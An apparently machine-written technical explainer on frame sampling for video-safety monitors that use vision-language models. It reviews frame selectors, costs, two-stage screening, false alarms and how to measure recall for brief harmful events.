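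The models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks that depend on physical contact. A typical failure is a peg that stops just short of its hole. Sparse sampling is unlikely to be the main cause of the low scores, because the peg stays where it is and later frames show it just as well. Cropping the frames to the relevant area raised the best model's score by about two points, so part of the difficulty is seeing small details.

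Other results also suggest that a few frames are often enough to judge success. In *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), a model that received ten frames, plus the final frames from any other cameras, reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 new attempts by the type of robot it had trained on. But on recordings from unfamiliar labs and robots, its AUC was 0.89, slightly below the 0.90 of the model it was based on. *OSCAR* (2026) reports that GPT-5, given 32 frames, agreed with people on 78 of 100 real robot clips. Its errors were mostly cautious, since it rejected 17 of the 50 successes but accepted only five of the 50 failures. The models in FailBench tended to make the opposite mistake and assume success when the evidence was unclear.

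Differences in frame sampling can also make evaluators hard to compare. *RoboGrade* (2026) gives Gemini 3.8 Flash one frame per second, Qwen3.8-27B two frames per second, and Gemma 4 31B a fixed 32 frames per camera view, regardless of clip length. On a ten-second clip, Gemma would get more than three times as many frames as Gemini, so if it did better, the reason could be the model or the extra frames.

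Sampling designed to judge success may also be poorly suited to finding harm. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) gives its evaluators 16 frames per robot video, ten spread over the whole video and six more from its second half, because the ending often reveals more about whether the robot succeeded. The first half therefore gets about five frames and the second about 11. In a 32-second video, the first-half frames are roughly three seconds apart. If the robot briefly struck someone's hand at the start and then finished its task, the evaluator could easily miss the blow and correctly report a success.

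## Choosing which frames to check

An hour of video comes to 3,600 frames at one frame per second and 28,800 at eight. At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million tokens, checking that hour in Full HD costs about $39 at the lower rate and $310 at the higher one. Shrinking the frames to 384 by 384 pixels cuts the cost by more than 90% but makes small objects harder to recognise.

| Frame size | Tokens per frame | One hour at 1 fps | One hour at 8 fps |
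|---|---|---|---|
| Full HD | 2,691 | 9.7 million tokens, $39 | 77.5 million tokens, $310 |
| 384 × 384 | 196 | 0.7 million tokens, $2.82 | 5.6 million tokens, $22.58 |

Even with the small frames, a camera that runs day and night would cost about $68 a day at 1 fps and $542 at 8 fps. Most of that would be spent on frames in which nothing happens. Checking only the frames that matter would be cheaper, but something would have to pick them out before the main model has examined the video.

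### The sampling dilemma

Qu, Tang and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Does Your Vision-Language Model Get Lost in the Long Video Sampling Dilemma?* with an hour of footage from a camera worn on a shopping trip. One frame per minute, or 60 in all, is enough to work out which places the person visited. Working out the order in which they bagged their groceries takes about one frame per second, or 3,600 frames for the whole hour. If the system already knew which minute to check, it would need only 60.

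Their benchmark, LSDBench, has 1,304 multiple-choice questions like the one about the groceries. The videos average 45 minutes, and the relevant part lasts about three. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 56.2% of the questions correctly with about 2,700 frames from the full video, and 64.8% with only the 180 or so frames from the relevant part, which also cost less to process. It got 29.1% from the text alone.

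Qu and colleagues propose sampling in two passes. The first takes four frames per minute and keeps a quarter of them, chosen to differ from their neighbours. A vision-language model compares these frames with the question and picks the stretches of video that probably contain the answer. The second pass samples those stretches at one frame per second, and the model answers from the new frames. Qwen2.5-VL scored 52.2% with about 225 frames in total, compared with 52.5% with 768 evenly spaced frames.

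This would probably work less well for a monitor. LSDBench's questions include cues about where to look, such as the supermarket checkout, and a supermarket stays in view for minutes. A monitor has no such cue for when harm happens. At four frames per minute, a half-second shove has a 3% chance of appearing in the first pass, and the method may then discard the frame that shows it, because it keeps only a quarter of the frames. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the first pass can miss critical information.

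Other selectors score each candidate frame by its relevance to the question. AKS, which did no better than even spacing on Moment-Video, balances relevance against coverage of the rest of the video. GenS uses a small vision-language model trained to pick relevant frames. In *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested both on 8,000 short clips in which they had planted an unrelated image for less than a second. Each method could keep one frame for every two seconds of video.

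With a generic instruction, GenS kept a frame of the planted image in 15.3% of the clips, compared with 12.9% for evenly spaced sampling. Replacing that instruction with a question about what the image showed, along with the possible answers, raised this to 65.0%. The same change raised AKS from 65.1% to 71.7%. A relevance-based selector, especially GenS, can therefore depend heavily on how well its instructions describe the event. A monitor would need instructions for every harm on its list, and would have none for a harm that nobody had thought of.

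AKS and GenS both did much worse than even spacing on real recordings of crime and violence, with one frame for every ten seconds of video. With the generic instruction, AKS picked a frame from 27.8% of the annotated events and GenS from 29.9%, while even spacing picked one from 60.6%. Both methods probably bunched their frames together, as AKS did on Moment-Video.

### Selecting frames without a question

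Zhao and colleagues propose a different method, InfoShot, which needs no question. It looks for frames that differ from their surroundings, in three steps:

1. A small image network turns each frame into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. On long videos, it does this for ten frames per second.
2. InfoShot cuts the video into shots at the points where the frames before and after differ most. It makes half as many shots as there are frames in the budget.
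3. From each shot it keeps one typical frame and one unusual frame.

To find the unusual frame, let $g_i$ be the average similarity of frame $i$ to the other frames in its shot, and let $v_i$ be its dissimilarity to the frames right beside it. After rescaling both to run from 0 to 1, InfoShot picks the frame with the highest value of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - g_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}v_i.$$

InfoShot kept a frame of the planted image in 84.7% of the clips, with rates ranging from 65% to 98% across the four kinds of insertion. Even spacing kept one in 12.9% of the clips, which, by the coverage formula, implies that the images lasted about a quarter of a second on average. Even spacing would need more than three frames per second to match InfoShot, which kept one frame for every two seconds of video.

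The gain came almost entirely from the unusual frames. When Zhao and colleagues replaced each of them with a random frame from the same shot, the hit rate fell to 8.7%. When they used a second typical frame instead, it fell to 1.0%, far below the rate for even spacing. A method that chooses representative frames will select against brief events.

The main model, Qwen2.5-VL, identified the planted image in 65.3% of the clips, so it must have failed to identify at least 23% of the images that InfoShot had passed to it.

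The planted images were close to a best case for this method because they had nothing to do with the rest of the video. On real recordings of crime and violence, InfoShot selected a frame from 63.8% of events, compared with 60.6% for frames spaced evenly ten seconds apart. Even spacing already caught most events, evidently because they lasted many seconds, so there was less to gain. A real harmful act also tends to resemble what surrounds it. For example, a hand slipping a wallet out of a coat changes only a small part of the picture. ByteDance uses InfoShot in TikTok's moderation system, where Zhao and colleagues report substantially higher recall (the share of harmful items flagged) but give no figures.

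Running a neural network on ten frames per second also takes time. In *Codec-guided Selection Cheaply Removes Redundant Frames for Video LMMs*, Zanella, Naeem and colleagues (2026) timed three selectors that, like InfoShot, run a network on every candidate frame. On videos of 45 to 60 minutes, choosing the frames took a median of 61 to 116 seconds. On two benchmarks of long videos, using any of the three selectors took longer overall than giving the model every candidate frame.

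Their own method, CodecSelect, took 2.3 seconds on the same videos because it reuses work done when the video was compressed. Compression software predicts each frame from others and stores what the prediction missed. Two quantities in the file therefore show how much is new in a frame: the size of the prediction error, and the share of the picture that the software had to store without reference to other frames. CodecSelect averages the two into a novelty score. It then goes through the video in steps of half a second and keeps a frame once

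$$\text{novelty since the last kept frame} + \text{time since the last kept frame} \ge 1\text{ second}.$$

The method scales novelty so that a second of video with average novelty adds one second to the total. A stretch with no change gets one frame per second, and a stretch with at least average change gets two.

The time term matters because novelty scores compare each frame only with nearby ones, so they stay low during a gradual change such as a slow pan. The term also limits the gap between frames to one second, unless a cap on the number of frames requires a higher threshold. When Zanella and colleagues instead kept the frames with the highest novelty, a third of the videos had gaps of more than two seconds.

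Across four models and three benchmarks of short clips, CodecSelect kept 64% of the frames, matched the accuracy of the full 2 fps sample (66.0% for both) and cut the time per question by 36%. But the same number of evenly spaced frames was just as accurate, so which frames were kept made no measurable difference on these clips. On LongVideoBench, CodecSelect scored 67.4%, against 65.7% for the same total number of frames sampled at a fixed rate. These results don't show how well CodecSelect handles brief events, because many questions in such benchmarks don't depend on any.

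*SafeWatch*, a model for moderating user videos, instead divides the video into events and takes one frame from each. Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2024) started with software that detects cuts between shots and had people correct its output on 742 videos, mostly by merging shots that belonged to the same event. They used these videos to train and test a small network that finds the boundaries between events. On 74 test videos, the network had an F1 score of 94.6, compared with 87.8 and 82.4 for two general shot detectors. F1 is high only if a system finds most of the real boundaries and reports few false ones.

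Chen and colleagues justify this by observing that unsafe behaviour is usually consistent within an event. That is reasonable for a clip of someone smoking. But if a half-second shove interrupts a two-minute conversation and the network treats the whole scene as one event, a randomly chosen frame has a 0.4% chance of showing the shove. Security footage from a fixed camera has no cuts, so a detector adapted from shot detection may find few boundaries in it.

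SafeWatch did much better overall than the general models of 2024, averaging 72.6% accuracy across six categories of harm in real videos, compared with 43.4% for GPT-4o. But it had been trained on the same collection that supplied the test videos, and training the underlying model on that collection without SafeWatch's other additions raised its accuracy from 29.1% to 62.0%. Chen and colleagues didn't report how accuracy changed with a different way of sampling frames.

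### How a selector can lose the event

All these methods have to decide which frames matter before the main model receives any. If the selector drops the only frame that shows a weapon, the main model cannot recover that frame, however capable the model is. In the formula $D = C \times R$, the selector determines coverage, $C$, and a better main model raises only recognition, $R$.

| Method | What it examines first | What it passes on | How it can miss a brief event |
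|---|---|---|---|
| Two-pass search | Four frames per minute | Frames from stretches that seem relevant | The event falls between the first frames |
| InfoShot | Ten frames per second on long videos | A typical and an unusual frame per shot | Another frame in the shot looks more unusual |
| CodecSelect | Compression data for every frame | One or two frames per second | The event falls between the half-second steps |
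| SafeWatch | The video, for boundaries between events | One frame per event | The frame comes from another moment |

CodecSelect can detect a brief event without keeping a frame that shows it. Its novelty scores cover every frame, so a bright flash will register, but the method can only keep frames at half-second intervals. If the flash lasts a tenth of a second and falls between two of those frames, the score may lead CodecSelect to keep the next available frame, after the flash has ended. A developer could fix this by letting the method keep the frame where the score peaked.

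InfoShot can keep an unusual frame, but only one per shot, so it could keep a harmless camera flash and miss a harmful act in the same shot. SafeWatch can also lose evidence at a further stage, when it discards most of the visual tokens that seem irrelevant to each safety rule. Removing up to 90% of the tokens lowered accuracy by less than one point, but removing 95% lowered it by about seven.

Evenly spaced frames are certain to catch anything that stays visible for longer than the interval between them. Most selectors don't guarantee this, but a developer can keep part of the guarantee by splitting the frame budget. With 60 frames per minute, 30 could be evenly spaced to catch anything visible for at least two seconds, and a selector could choose the other 30.

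### Two-stage screening

Instead of choosing frames, a system can choose which clips deserve an expensive check. A fast first stage processes everything, and a slower second stage examines only what the first passes on. Suppose the first stage passes on 95% of harmful clips and the second recognises 90% of those. Together they catch

$$0.95 \times 0.90 = 85.5\%.$$

Of 1,000 harmful clips, the first stage drops 50 and the second misses another 95. Even a perfect second stage couldn't recover the first 50. The second stage's 90% detection rate must also be measured on harmful clips that the first stage sent to it, since these may be easier or harder to detect than harmful clips in general.

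*SAFELENS* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system for moderating user videos. It samples 2 to 20 frames per clip, at no more than one per second. A small vision-language model processes the frames and the safety rules in a single pass, without generating text. A tiny classifier then uses the model's internal state to assign a probability to "safe" and to each of six categories of harm. If the highest probability is at least 90%, the system returns that label. Otherwise, another model describes each frame, and the vision-language model reasons in writing from the frames, the descriptions and the probabilities.

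The first stage takes about 0.04 seconds per clip and the second takes about 5.02 seconds. If a share $q$ of clips needs the second stage, the average time is $0.04 + 5.02q$. The measured average was 1.76 seconds, which implies that about a third of clips needed the second stage. On 535 AI-generated test clips, the combined system averaged 76.7% across the seven categories, the same as running the second stage on every clip. The first stage alone scored 73.1%, and GPT-5.4 scored 59.1%.

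Training data accounts for part of that result. Nahin and colleagues trained SafeLens on the roughly 48,000 SafeWatch clips left after they tried to remove the mislabelled ones. The same system scored 73.9% when trained on the unfiltered clips. The average also doesn't reflect a weakness on safe videos. SafeLens correctly passed 79.5% of the safe test clips, compared with 90.8% for GPT-5.4, so it flagged about one safe clip in five. On a separate set of real videos, it correctly passed 90.5% of the safe ones.

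In SafeLens, the first stage can label a clip safe or harmful without sending it to the second stage, so its confident mistakes are final. It decided 67.4% of 644 validation clips by itself and was right about 94.9% of those, which leaves roughly 22 errors. Some would have been false alarms or the wrong category of harm, so the number of harmful clips it missed would be lower. Nahin and colleagues also used these clips to filter the training data and choose the threshold, so errors may be more common on new videos.

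A stricter threshold would send more doubtful clips to the second stage, but it wouldn't help with a brief event that falls between the sampled frames. The validation clips last a minute on average, so 20 frames would be three seconds apart, and a 0.54-second event would have an 18% chance of appearing in one. If it doesn't appear, the first stage may rate the clip safe with high confidence and be correct about every frame it received. The second stage uses the same frames, so it would have no new evidence.

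For brief events, it would make more sense to give the fast first stage many more frames. The test clips average six seconds, so SafeLens typically received about six frames from each. At the same speed, the first stage could process an hour of video at 8 fps, in groups of six frames, in just over three minutes, while the slower second stage would need almost seven hours. The second stage could then be used mainly on the moments around those the first flagged. False alarms would need to be monitored, though. If the first stage wrongly flagged 1% of the hour's 4,800 groups, the second would have to check 48 harmless moments.

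### False alarms on real feeds

In *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) show how much false alarms can matter. They used simulated teenage accounts to collect 168,165 videos recommended by the Chinese apps Douyin and Kwai, and trained a vision-language model to find those that could harm teenagers. By default, the model received one frame every two seconds, along with the video's title, a transcript of the speech and any on-screen text.

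On a balanced test set of about 350 videos, the model had a recall of 92.0% and wrongly flagged 3.43% of harmless videos. On another 1,000 videos, taken from live streams, it had a recall of 97.95% and wrongly flagged 4.30% of the harmless ones. These are good results for such sparse sampling, but they are probably weak evidence of how well the model catches brief events. Using only the first ten seconds of each video, which would be about five frames, the model was still right 93.4% of the time, compared with 94.3% for whole videos. Most of the harmful videos must therefore have shown or mentioned the harm early on. A model that used only text was right 78.6% of the time.

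The researchers classed 6.1% of the videos in the feeds as harmful. If the model's false positive rate there were also 3.43%, and nobody removed the false alarms, more than half of the videos it flagged would be harmless. The true share could be much lower, since the 3.43% apparently comes from just six videos. But when harmful videos are rare, even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

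False positives limit how much a developer can gain by sampling the same video several times, for instance at different frame rates, and flagging it if any run does. Each extra run gives the monitor another chance to catch a brief event, but also to flag a harmless video by mistake. Four runs with a false positive rate of 3.43% each would flag 13% of harmless videos if their errors were independent. The real figure would probably be lower, because the runs would tend to wrongly flag the same videos.

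### Stating a monitor's limit

The length of the shortest event that a monitor is certain to sample is more useful to a buyer than a quoted frame rate, which doesn't show which events the monitor can detect. For evenly spaced frames, this length is the interval between frames on the longest recording that the monitor accepts. With SafeLens's maximum of 20 frames, it is about three seconds for a one-minute clip and 30 seconds for a ten-minute one. If the monitor needs two frames of an event to reach a verdict, these lengths double. A selector like InfoShot has no such minimum unless its developer also limits the gap between frames.

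A monitor can miss an event even when its frames include it, so a developer should also measure recall for events of different lengths. The table shows the expected recall if one frame is enough to recognise an event and the monitor recognises 90% of the events in its frames. The first Nova models use an interval of 3.75 seconds for an hour of video.

| Length of event | Recall with a frame every second | Recall with a frame every 3.75 seconds |
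|---|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds | 23% | 6% |
| 0.5 seconds | 45% | 12% |
| 1 second | 90% | 24% |
| 2 seconds | 90% | 48% |
| 4 seconds | 90% | 90% |

On a test set in which every event lasted at least four seconds, both monitors would score 90%.

A developer can measure recall for events of different lengths by planting test events in footage from the place where the monitor will operate. Each event should start at a random time and have a known duration. The complete system, including any frame selector and first stage, should process the recording. The developer should also run the monitor on the same footage without the events. If it flags 10% of those recordings anyway, some of its apparent detections are due to chance.

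A perfect score in such a test still leaves some uncertainty. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. With 300 trials and a miss rate of 1%, this is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 4.9\%.$$

If there are no misses in 300 trials, we can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a miss. With three misses in 300 trials, the upper limit is about 2.6%. Each event length needs its own trials, so testing five lengths to the 1% standard takes at least 1,500 trials.

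The trials must also be independent. Three hundred copies of one staged theft, filmed by the same camera in the same light, provide much less evidence than 300 different staged thefts, because a monitor that fails to recognise the first copy will probably fail to recognise the rest.

The result also applies only to events like those in the test. InfoShot beat even spacing by 72 points on unrelated images planted in the video, but by only three points on real crime and violence. A developer who tested it only with planted images would greatly overestimate how much it helps detect thefts. Staging brief thefts or scuffles with actors in front of the actual camera would be a more realistic test, though staging hundreds of them would cost much more than planting images.
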